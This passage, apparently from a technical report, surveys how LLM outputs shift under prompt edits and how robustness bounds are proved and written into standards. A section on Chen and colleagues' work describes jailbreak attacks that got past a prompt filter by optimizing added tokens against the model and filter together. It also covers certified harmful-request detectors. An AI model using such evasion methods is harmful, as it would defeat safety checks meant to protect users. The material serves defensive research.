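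Running many tests also produces some false alarms. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of edits tested, which gives about 0.006 for eight roles. Of the 18 significant results across the nine models, only two are certain to meet this threshold. Both are for the comedian role, on GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, and have p-values below 0.001.

### Another embedding, another verdict

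The results above use one embedding model, OpenAI's ada-002. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with three others, all four medical roles became significant under each of them, with effect sizes between 0.02 and 0.09. The robot had a larger effect than the medical supervisor under ada-002, but a smaller one under the Jasper embedding model (0.04 against 0.09). The comedian and the child still had much larger effects than the medical roles under all three of the other models.

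Changing the distance measure had a similar effect. In a repeat of the experiment, only the reviewer and child roles were significant with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The comedian was also significant with a Wasserstein distance, and all eight roles were significant with each of three versions of the energy distance (another way of comparing two samples). The results for the medical roles contradict Rauba and colleagues' claim that the significance decisions are consistent across measures.

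Telling a model to act as a doctor almost certainly changes some token probabilities, so a sensitive enough measure will detect a difference. Only an equivalence test could show that the difference is small enough to ignore. Prompt length also matters. None of the eight roles had a significant effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, although most did at some shorter length.

Rauba and colleagues also tested edits that ought to change the reply. Their prompts described patients and asked for advice on heart disease. Some edits changed an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, and others changed the cholesterol or diabetes information enough to put the patient in a different risk group. A good model's replies should shift after the second kind of edit but not the first. Phi-3 did this best when the tester accepted a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. Such a test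 would also catch a generator that gives every patient the same answer.

### Rewording one sentence of a medical question

A tester who has the model's probabilities can avoid embeddings. *POSIX* (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), an early index of prompt sensitivity, takes a reply to one wording of a prompt and measures how much its log-probability changes under another wording. This change is a log-likelihood ratio. If replies are sampled using the first wording and the ratios are averaged without taking absolute values, the result is the KL divergence between the two output distributions.

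In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of the answer options directly. Some studies swap a patient's gender and attribute any change in the answer to bias, but the team suspected that any edit of the same size would have a similar effect. They took 919 multiple-choice medical questions in which gender was irrelevant and compared the gender swap with a paraphrase of one sentence that changed about as many tokens.

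| Model | Edit | Answers changed | Average Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 8B | Gender swap | 14.9% | 0.101 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 8B | Paraphrase | 14.1% | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 70B | Gender swap | 7.4% | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 70B | Paraphrase | 6.0% | 0.032 |

For the smaller model, the two edits were statistically indistinguishable. For the larger one, the gender swap had a slightly greater effect.

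These divergences can be converted into the template's terms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence on this scale never exceeds the total variation, and the square-root bound given earlier sets an upper limit on the total variation. For the paraphrases, the average total variation between the two sets of answer probabilities was between 0.10 and 0.36 for the 8B model and between 0.03 and 0.21 for the 70B model. A promise of r = 0.05 for such paraphrases would fail on at least some questions for the 8B model, even though the edit changed only one sentence.

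Yang and colleagues use paraphrases as a baseline, which makes sense for deciding whether a model is biased. For robustness, however, the shift caused by the paraphrase is itself what we want to measure. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each change about one answer in seven, the fact that they have the same effect is not evidence that the model is robust.

They also revisited an earlier study of triage, in which Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients, including whether the patient could manage at home. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added uncertain phrases such as "I think" or colourful language such as exclamations. Only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than that of a matched paraphrase, all for colourful language on the 8B model. In one of them, colourful language changed the answer to the home question 17 percentage points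 more often than the paraphrase did.

Yang and colleagues also compared the effect of each edit with the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The effect exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Statistical significance can be a misleading measure of the size of a shift. For example, the gender swap moved the two models' answers to the home question by almost the same amount, with divergences of 0.0201 and 0.0192, but the result was significant only for the 70B model, whose repeated answers varied less.

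### Larger edits and larger shifts

The Lipschitz condition allows the shift to grow in proportion to the edit. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens in the triage prompts. Over that range, the share of the 8B model's answers to the home question that changed rose from 6% to 14%, whereas proportional growth would have taken it to 72%. Some of the 6% probably comes from sampling, since each answer is a majority vote over three replies at temperature 0.7, and the test covers only 100 patients. Still, a Lipschitz constant large enough for the smallest edits would allow much larger shifts than the largest edits produced.

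An average divergence also doesn't show the direction of a shift. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, and the average divergence rose by 0.005. The model was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to matter. But when it is evenly split, the same shift lowers the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38, always against women. Under a bound on the average divergence, this model would count as almost perfectly stable.

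### Typing errors, dialects and formatting

*PARSE*, a master's thesis by Lacalamita (2026), tested whether the form of a user's English changes what the model recommends. Its software rewrites a prompt by applying rules for 189 grammatical features found in varieties of English, adding typing errors, or asking a language model to translate the prompt into a dialect. Lacalamita used it to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B on requests for film recommendations and on questions about whether sharing certain information in education is appropriate.

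Grammatical rewrites had minimal effects, but typing errors and dialect changed the output significantly in both tasks. The recommended films became more generic and had higher ratings, and the privacy judgements became more restrictive. All three models shifted in the same direction. Typing errors may have had a larger effect than grammatical rewrites because a misspelling can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. Lacalamita measured features such as a film's rating and genre, so by the data-processing inequality, the distribution of full film lists must have shifted at least as much as the distribution of these features.

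Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, tested how paraphrasing a request affects the replies of nine older models. They collected replies to differently worded versions of the same request, at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3, and measured the cosine distance between the replies' embeddings. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5, 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.45 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.64 for GPT-2 Large and 0.65 for GPT-Neo. The ranking of the models stayed the same under three embedding models. But two replies to the same wording would also differ, probably considerably at a temperature of 1.3, so the figures may reflect how varied each model's replies are as much as how strongly they change with the wording.

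Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, measured how much accuracy three open models lost when they changed either the format of the prompt or its text, for example with typing errors, invisible characters and markup. They tried 200 random changes on each of 200 examples per task. The table gives the average loss of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged equally over the classes) as a share of the accuracy on unchanged prompts.

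| Model | Loss from format changes | Loss from text changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 2.8% |

These averages overstate the usual loss, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks where the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. They also used base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions as chatbots have. In a smaller test on short written answers, text changes lowered Qwen's score by 34 percentage points on school mathematics and 36 on trivia questions.

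A drop in accuracy gives a lower limit on the shift. If the model always returns its most likely label, accuracy can fall by 18 points only if at least 18% of the labels change, with classes weighted equally. Llama's loss from format changes corresponds to about that much, since every selected task started with an accuracy of at least 70%. The average total variation at temperature 0 was therefore at least about 0.18. It could be much higher, because changes from one wrong label to another, or from wrong to right, don't add to the loss.

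Zhou and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt often push a model's logits in a consistent direction. They estimated this push with a linear regression and subtracted it. For format changes, the correction recovered 93% of the lost accuracy for Qwen but only 20% for Llama, with wide variation between tasks. It usually lowered accuracy somewhat on unchanged prompts.

### The judge's prompt is a prompt too

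Tests of long replies often use a language model as the judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that such judges agreed poorly with themselves when the researchers rephrased the judging instructions. The rephrased instructions were close in meaning by an embedding measure (0.93 on average), but human raters scored their equivalence at only 76 out of 100. A tester who words the judge's instructions differently for the original and edited prompts could therefore mistake a shift in the judge for a shift in the generator. Using the same instructions for both avoids this, but the size of the measured shift still depends on which instructions the tester chose.

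The measured shift can also depend on which paraphrases are chosen. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how original a model's invented creatures are, tested five rewordings of its prompt with ten replies each. One model averaged 5.16 on the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 on the others. But one rewording stated that the creature had evolved on its planet, and another asked how it lived. These two may not belong in B(x), and leaving them out could change the result.

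### Newer models and untested edits

The studies by Rauba, Li, Yang, Zhou and Lacalamita used open models, mostly with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and commercial models released by 2024, so some of their results may not hold for the largest models of 2026. Larger models shifted less in the medical questions, and newer ones drifted less than GPT-2 in the paraphrase study, so the figures above may be too high for current chatbots. Results that depend on a particular model's weaknesses, such as Gemma's reaction to medical roles, are the least likely to carry over. Models that reason at length before answering also need a different measurement, because the probabilities of the answer options depend on the reasoning the model has just written. A tester has to average over many samples of that reasoning.

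All these studies test edits that someone chose or a program generated, and none bounds the largest possible shift. More random testing would help only partly. Suppose a tester could measure the shift exactly for 200 random edits, as many as Zhou and colleagues tried per example, and none exceeded r. With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of edits of that kind would exceed r. If the edits were drawn from the 12 million two-letter changes to a 200-letter prompt, up to about 180,000 of those changes could still exceed r.

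## Can a bound be proved for every small change to a prompt?

A bound can be proved for every small change to a prompt, for a model of any size, but the proof relies on hiding most of the prompt from the model. Proofs that analyse the network itself leave the prompt intact, but so far they cover only small models or single components of models.

### Why testing isn't enough

A 100-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has about 5 million variants with one token replaced and about 1.2 × 10^13 with two replaced. Inserting one token gives another 5 million. A tester who can see log-probabilities can reuse the same replies to the original prompt for every variant, but has to score each reply again with each variant as the prompt. Measuring the shift for all 5 million one-token replacements to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that accurate, takes 3,823 replies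 and 19 billion scorings. At 1,000 scorings a second, that takes about seven months. The two-token replacements would take about 2.7 million years.

If B(x) is a short list, testing can prove a bound. For 200 chosen misspellings, 1,798 replies and about 360,000 scorings are enough to measure every shift to within 0.05, with the same confidence. For larger sets, finding one variant with a shift above r refutes the bound, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

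Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, showed how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the search for attacks. They tested a filter that rejects unnatural-looking prompts, among other defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse). With this filter, Llama-3-8B refused between 82% and 100% of 50 harmful requests under six attacks prepared against the unfiltered model. When the attacker instead optimized 20 added tokens against the model and filter together, the model refused none.

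Defences that randomly alter the prompt seemed to do much better, keeping the refusal rate between 64% and 82% on the same model under the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are so robust, because 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into one that looks harmless. They think the randomness mostly hampers the attacker's search, so the harmful variants exist but the attacker doesn't find them.

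### Following a set of prompts through the network

A verifier covers all the variants at once. It starts with a region that contains every permitted input and computes, for each operation in the network, a region that contains every possible result. Bound propagation does this with little computation by enclosing each curved function between two linear functions. If the final region contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds for every input in the starting region. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes this approach for attention layers and says that transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

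The regions are usually too large because the method treats related quantities as if they could vary separately. Suppose an attention layer averages the values at three positions, all equal to 10, and each weight can lie between 0.30 and 0.37. The weights always add up to 1, so the output is exactly 10, but a method that bounds each weight separately gives a range from 9 to 11.1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the weights to add up to 1 throughout the calculation, in work on models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2.

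*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds a whole attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, in a single step. On every head of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The paper also shows that CROWN's looseness comes from bounding one operation at a time, so choosing better straight-line bounds can't remove it. But each of the paper's certificates covers only changes to one head's input vectors, and the model has 144 heads. Looseness also builds up with depth. If every layer of a 32-layer model doubled it, the final bound would be about 4 billion times too wide.

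The tightness of the bound also depends on the shape of the starting region. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) explains that bound propagation can be tight when each input number varies within its own range but tends to be loose when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. In 768 dimensions, the size of a token's vector in GPT-2 small, the smallest box that encloses a ball has corners about 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a linear function can vary up to about 28 times as much over the box as over the ball.

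The largest language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained with a Lipschitz bound had 145 million parameters, close to GPT-2 small's 124 million and far fewer than today's chatbots have. When that model was as accurate as an ordinarily trained one, its bound was too loose to be useful.

Long replies add a separate difficulty, because a verifier that bounds the distribution of whole replies has to cover every prefix the model might write. There are already 2.5 billion possible prefixes of two tokens. Even a bound that held after every prefix would weaken as the reply got longer. A limit of 0.1 on the change in each token's log-probability still allowed a total variation of 0.74 over 500 tokens.

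### Showing the model ten tokens out of 100

Randomized smoothing requires no analysis of the network. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), an image classifier receives a random selection of pixels, with the rest blanked out. For a text generator, the system picks k of the prompt's n positions at random, masks the others, and returns one reply from the model to the masked prompt.

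The proof draws a pair of replies, one to the original prompt and one to a prompt in which an attacker has replaced d tokens. The system picks the same k positions for both. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k positions from n, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid all the replaced tokens. In those cases the model receives identical text from both prompts, so with the same random choices it writes the same reply. The two replies can therefore differ only if the selection includes a replaced token. Since total variation is at most the probability that paired replies differ,

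TV(P_x, P_x') ≤ 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 100, k = 10 and one replaced token, the chance of avoiding it is 90/100, so the bound is 0.10. With five replaced tokens, the bound is 1 − (90 · 89 · 88 · 87 · 86)/(100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96), or about 0.42.

The bound holds for any model, at any temperature and for replies of any length, and requires no sampling or confidence level. No tighter bound is possible without some knowledge of the model. If none of the replacement tokens appear in the original prompt, a model that outputs "yes" exactly when its input contains one of them reaches the bound.

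The drawback is that the model reads only a tenth of the prompt. In the triage example, the reply should depend on "not" and "breathing" together, but a selection of ten tokens includes both less than 1% of the time.

| Tokens shown, out of 100 | Largest shift, one replaced | Largest shift, five replaced | Chance of showing two given words together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.2% |
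| 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.9% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 25% |

No row in the table suits a triage system. If the model receives enough of the prompt to connect two words reliably, replacing even one token can shift its output distribution by half or more.

Adding random numbers to the tokens' vectors works in a similar way. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness as a bound on a Rényi-type divergence between output distributions. Processing the noisy input cannot increase this divergence, so it is enough to prove the bound for the noisy input. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a change of length s, the bound is s²/(2σ²).

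To keep the total variation from one replaced token to 0.10, σ has to be about four times the distance s between the old vector and the new one. With 768 numbers per vector, the noise added to a vector is about 110 times as long as the change, and every position needs noise because the defender doesn't know which token will change. Other kinds of noise wouldn't help much, since by Zheng and colleagues' measure, Gaussian noise exceeds the smallest possible amount only by a factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

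### Random words instead of blanks

A bound on total variation only weakly limits how much the probability of a rare event can change. Replacing the hidden tokens with random words instead of blanks gives a much better limit. Suppose the system keeps each token with probability 0.1 and otherwise replaces it with a random one from the vocabulary of 50,000. Any text that the model could receive from the edited prompt could then also come from the original, and if the edit changed one token, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 5,555.

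The probability of a one-in-a-million reply can therefore rise to at most 0.0056 after one change and about 0.016 after two. With blanks, the limits would be 0.10 and 0.19. The drawback of the lower limits is that the model has to infer which tenth of its input is genuine.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison for safety detectors. When the detector score on the original prompt is the same for both methods, random replacement gives a certificate at least as strong as masking, provided each original token remains more likely than any other token. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the vocabulary grows.

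### Answering from a fixed distribution part of the time

A simpler construction leaves the prompt alone. With probability λ the system ignores it and draws the reply from a fixed distribution G, such as a set of standard messages. Otherwise it samples from the model as usual. The output distribution becomes

Q_x = (1 − λ) P_x + λ G.

When the prompt changes from x to x', the G part cancels, so TV(Q_x, Q_x') = (1 − λ) · TV(P_x, P_x'), which is at most 1 − λ. This bound holds for any two prompts, while the masking bound weakens with each replaced token.

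To keep the shift to 0.10, λ has to be 0.9, so nine replies in ten do not depend on the question. A triage system built this way would tell most patients the same thing. However, G only has to be independent of the part of the prompt that may change. If a chatbot reads a web page before it answers, G could be the same model's reply without the page, and the bound would limit the effect of anything an attacker hid in the page. With λ at 0.9, though, only one answer in ten would be informed by the page.

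### What published certificates cover

Most published smoothing certificates guarantee that a decision, such as a class label, won't change. Proving this for a label only requires showing that its probability stays above a threshold, even if the rest of the distribution shifts a lot.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies a malware detector against a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted bytes. The detector deletes each byte of a file at random with probability p, classifies the remainder with a neural network, and takes a vote over many such runs. If an attacker makes r edits, the random deletions in the original and edited files can be paired so that the remainders are identical whenever every edited byte is deleted, which has probability at least p^r. If the network gives a verdict with probability μ on the original file, it therefore gives the same verdict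 on the edited file with probability at least μ − (1 − p^r). With two classes, the outcome of the vote stays the same as long as this bound exceeds one half.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median number of edits certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.9% | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

These results are for the smaller of two collections of Windows programs. On the larger one, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9% when the system deleted 99% of the bytes. For a 10-kilobyte file, a certificate for 128 edits covers more than 10^606 variants.

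The method works on files because they are long and redundant, and because Huang and colleagues trained the network on files with bytes missing. But at a deletion rate of 99.5%, a 100-token prompt would keep only half a token on average. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method to deletion rates that vary with the input.

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to a safety detector, a language model that judges whether a request is harmful. Their system masks each token with probability β and averages the detector's scores over many masked copies. If the average on the original prompt is p, then after d substitutions it is at least p − (1 − β^d), the same formula as for malware.

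For attacks anywhere in the prompt, β is set to 0.1, so the detector receives about nine-tenths of the text. The certificates are possible only because the alarm threshold is extremely low, at 0.000046. The average score could reach that threshold if one masked copy in 22,000 looked harmful. Even a detector that scored every masked copy 1 could be certified for at most four substitutions at this setting, because 0.1^4 is above the threshold and 0.1^5 is below it.

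The average certified radius for a detector built on GPT-4o was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.1 in a smaller set of configurations, the average radius fell to zero. They had chosen the original, lower threshold by calibrating on ordinary prompts, and they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the detector's false alarm rate. Each certificate required a million masked copies of the prompt.

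Longer, more repetitive prompts gave better results. At β = 0.25, repeating each request five times raised the average radius for Llama-3-8B with masking from 1.44 to 6.84, because more copies of the harmful words survived the masking. Ordinary prompts don't repeat requests this way.

The formula is a total variation bound applied to one event, so we can also calculate what each certified setting implies for the whole output distribution.

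| System | Tokens or bytes hidden | Edits | Largest shift in total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | 99.5% | 128 bytes | 0.47 |
| Chen and colleagues, edits anywhere | 10% | 1 token | 0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues, edits anywhere | 10% | 2 tokens | 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues, edits after a fixed opening | 25% | 6 tokens | 0.9998 |

A detector can still give a correct alarm under a shift of 0.99 if its threshold is low enough, but a bound that large is useless for a text generator. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify a model's replies by replacing the detector's score with a judge's verdict on the replies, but they expect this to remain difficult in practice.

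Their work also shows why a larger radius isn't always better. For each harmful request, they estimated how many tokens someone would have to change to remove the harmful meaning. On average, a detector could have a radius of at most 2.12 and still agree with a human reader. A detector certified beyond that point has to flag some harmless requests.

Other work on language models also certifies decisions. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths a text classifier by masking words and replacing them with similar ones. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues study models that take images as well as text. They use an oracle to classify the replies, and their guarantee holds if the oracle's error rate has a known limit. They found that certification needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual, with little loss.

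SmoothLLM is a defence that alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. Its certificate depends on a stronger assumption, which nobody can check for attacks that don't yet exist. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the guarantee applies if the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning it stops working once k of its characters have changed.

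### Returning the most central reply

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) handles outputs such as images or sets, for which a majority vote makes no sense. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, looks for the smallest ball, under a distance suited to the task, that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the output at the centre.

Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted change to the input. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the changed input's outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share at least one output, so by the triangle inequality their centres are at most 2R apart. In practice the limit is 3R, because the system finds the smallest ball only approximately.

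With token masking, the smoothing bound determines how large the ball must be. If the model sees 10 of 100 tokens, replacing one token can move at most 0.10 of the probability, so a ball that holds more than 0.60 of the replies to the original prompt still holds more than half after the change.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on images with Gaussian noise, using 10,000 to a million noisy copies to certify each input. For a face detector, they guaranteed that the box around a face would overlap by at least 80% with the box from the unaltered photograph. They also certified "total variation distance", which in that experiment measures how much two images differ, not the distance between probability distributions.

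The guarantee limits how far one representative output can move. For text, it would mean that a small change to the prompt leads to a reply close to the original, so its usefulness would depend on how distance is measured. If the measure puts "take one tablet" close to "take ten tablets", the system may return either. The method also works only if at least half of the replies resemble one another, and it makes replies that used to vary from run to run nearly constant.

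### A cap that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound for every possible prompt, including those an attacker has optimized. They compare each reply with a reference model G that never sees the prompt, rather than comparing two prompts. They train G only on texts from the intended domain, such as medical questions and answers, so it gives very low probabilities to anything else.

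Their system draws a reply y from the main model and accepts it only if

P_x(y) ≤ 2^(k·N) · G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a threshold. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failures it declines to answer. On each attempt, the system can return y only if its probability under the main model is within the limit. Over T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most T · 2^(k·N) · G(y), whatever the prompt.

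In the medical experiment, the threshold that best separated medical from other replies was k = 5.35, which makes the factor 2^(k·N) about 10^32 for a reply of 20 tokens. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how unlikely the reply is under G. If G gives each token a probability of 0.1 on average, the reply has probability 10^(−20) and the cap is far above 1, so it has no effect. At 0.01 per token, the cap is about 1.6 × 10^(−8), and at 0.001 it is about 10^(−28).

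The main model was Llama-3-8B, and G was a 184-million-parameter model the researchers trained from scratch. To set a certificate, they chose the threshold so that no answer in a test set on other subjects could have a probability above ε.

| Limit on each off-topic reply (ε) | Score on medical questions |
| --- | --- |
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10^(−5) | 66.7% |
| 10^(−10) | 47.7% |

The score counts a question only if the main model answers it correctly and the filter accepts the correct answer. At ε = 10^(−5), the filter wrongly rejected 15% of the medical test replies.

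The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic reply separately, not their total probability. Emde and colleagues calculate that a service receiving ten requests a second could limit a set of off-topic replies to about one a year with ε around 10^(−9). This works for a short list of replies, but a million differently worded replies with a probability of 10^(−9) each would together appear in one of every 1,000 requests. Nobody can list all the off-topic texts, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is intractable to compute.

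The cap doesn't limit how far a change in the prompt shifts the output either. "See a doctor today" and "stay at home" are both ordinary medical replies, so both are likely under G, and a misspelling in the prompt could swap one for the other without breaching the certificate. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for sentences that are similar but opposite in meaning, and describe the method as suited to "shushing" a model rather than aligning it. G also scores a reply without using the question. In their example, "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns but a terrible one about showers, and it would be equally likely under G in both cases.

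### Prompts drawn at random

Another weaker guarantee covers prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution, rather than every prompt. For example, to estimate how often a triage system gives different advice to men and women with the same symptoms, a tester could draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection and change the patient's gender in each. A judge then compares each pair of replies and counts a failure if they are not equivalent. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 draws would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. So if the tester sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With three failures, the limit would be about 2.6%.

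This calculation needs only the replies, so it works on any commercial service. It treats the whole system as a black box, including the judge, whose mistakes either count as failures or hide real ones. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million draws with no failures.

The result depends on how the tester samples the prompts. A 1% limit on the failure rate under randomly generated typing errors may not hold for patients who write in a second language, whose errors follow different patterns. Because the rate is an average, it can also be low even if particular edits always cause a failure, and an attacker would look for those edits.

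Zhou and colleagues certify robustness to random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, both for single examples and for a population of examples. Their certificates measure how close a model's answer is to switching. Correcting for the consistent push from these changes increased the share of examples they could certify and strengthened the guarantee for the population. The certificates apply to answers chosen from fixed options, and Zhou and colleagues leave extending the correction to long replies for future work.

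## Could a robustness standard or audit use such a bound?

A standard could use such a bound with little new wording. International standards on neural networks already define stability as the template does, except that they assume one output for each input. But they leave the developer to decide which input changes count and how far the output may shift, and there are no agreed values for either.

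### Stability and sensitivity in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series by two international standards bodies on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a network) and sets out four properties. Stability is how much the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much it varies. Relevance ranks inputs by their influence on the output. Reachability is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states, such as a failure.

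Under Part 2, a stability criterion has to hold over a whole domain (a defined set of inputs), not just a list of examples. Whoever writes the criterion has to state the possible inputs, the possible outputs and the expected property. They can ask whether the variation stays under a threshold, as the template does, or how large the domain can be before the output changes.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, so its final wording may differ. The December 2025 version defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO, 2025). It defines sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood", or as the variation in the model's confidence. National bodies' voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*).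 ISO still listed the standard as under development in June.

The draft suggests a stability test that swaps neighbouring characters in many texts and counts how often the output changes. The system passes if the failure rate is below a threshold the organization set beforehand. This works for a classifier, but the triage generator gives two different letters in 46% of paired runs on the same prompt, so with a 5% threshold it would fail even without typing errors.

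The draft has no clause on systems that sample their output. It suggests taking lower entropy in a model's predictions as a sign of greater robustness, but this can be wrong for a generator. Lowering the triage temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats, but increases the distribution shift caused by the typo from 0.10 to 0.12.

The clause on deployment suits text generators better. It recommends checking that a system still meets its thresholds after a change of hardware or software, including any change in the order of arithmetic operations. Changes in that order made the Thinking Machines replies differ, and a change of serving software shifted the replies that Price and colleagues measured.

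### Standards for generators and for the AI Act

ISO's series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, comes closer to chatbots. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies general software-testing standards to AI, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025). Part 3 covers verification and validation, and the summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* lists non-deterministic outputs among the challenges and formal methods as a way to demonstrate robustness. Part 8 is for systems that turn a prompt into text. Its scope covers quality, including safety, and methods such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but doesn't mention a limit on how far replies may shift. According to ISO, a working group has prepared a draft.

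Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article leaves metrics and acceptable thresholds to harmonised standards. These are voluntary but carry legal weight, because regulators presume that a provider who follows them complies with the Act. Tamponi and colleagues found that existing and planned robustness standards dealt almost entirely with neural networks as a single category and largely left out generative models.

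The European standards were due in April 2025, but the one on robustness is at an early stage. In December 2025, the Spanish AI agency AESIA (2025) still expected it to be half of prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". That number now refers to a standard on transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and accuracy has become Part 4. Robustness is Part 5, and the German standards body DIN's project entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives its start date as 4 August 2026.

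AESIA's guide is not binding, but it includes a worked example for text. To check a system that detects false reports, the tester replaces 5% of the words in each report with random Spanish words. In a 200-word report that is ten words, and one of them may be the word that states what happened. A good system might then have reason to change its verdict, so this perturbation set has the same problem as one that includes every one-character edit to a patient's temperature.

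Tamponi and colleagues argue that such choices can't be made once for all systems. They compare two medical image classifiers of the same general type. One detects kidney cancer, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other detects signs of tuberculosis, and its developers trained it on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones. Neither test would have been much use to the other team. They therefore want every robustness claim to specify what has to stay stable and against which changes. They also consider the usual idea, that small changes in input cause small changes in output, too abstract to apply. The template is a version of that idea that leaves B(x), D and r to be filled in.

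They propose general standards for shared principles and separate ones for each field. For text generators, a general standard could set the form of the bound and what a claim must state. A medical standard could then specify which edits to a patient's message should not matter.

### Rewriting the clauses for distributions

The stability clause needs the least change. Part 2 already asks for the set of possible outputs, and for a generator this can be the set of output distributions. The definition in the draft of Part 3 could then read:

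*Stability: ability of an AI system, under stated sampling settings, to keep its output distribution within a stated divergence r of the original for all specified perturbations of the input.*

"Invariant output" is the case r = 0, which a sampler on ordinary servers can't reach. The failure rate in Part 3 also needs a new definition. A test instance becomes a pair of prompts, and it fails if the divergence between their output distributions exceeds r. The developer then has to state two thresholds, r and the share of pairs whose divergence may exceed it.

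The sensitivity clause is ambiguous for a sampler. AESIA's example is an insulin pump, where the neighbourhood is simply a range of doses. For text, it could mean that each reply to the edited prompt has to resemble the original reply, which a sampler can fail without any edit. It could also mean a neighbourhood of the distribution, which would repeat the stability clause. A more useful version would use the Lipschitz condition and add a lower limit for changes that matter:

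*Sensitivity: ability of an AI system to keep the shift in its output distribution at or below L times the size of the input change, and to shift by at least s on specified pairs of inputs that require different outputs.*

A triage system that ignores the word "not" would fail the lower limit. The limit would also clear up a note in Part 2 that describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. "Less likely" there looks like a slip for "more likely".

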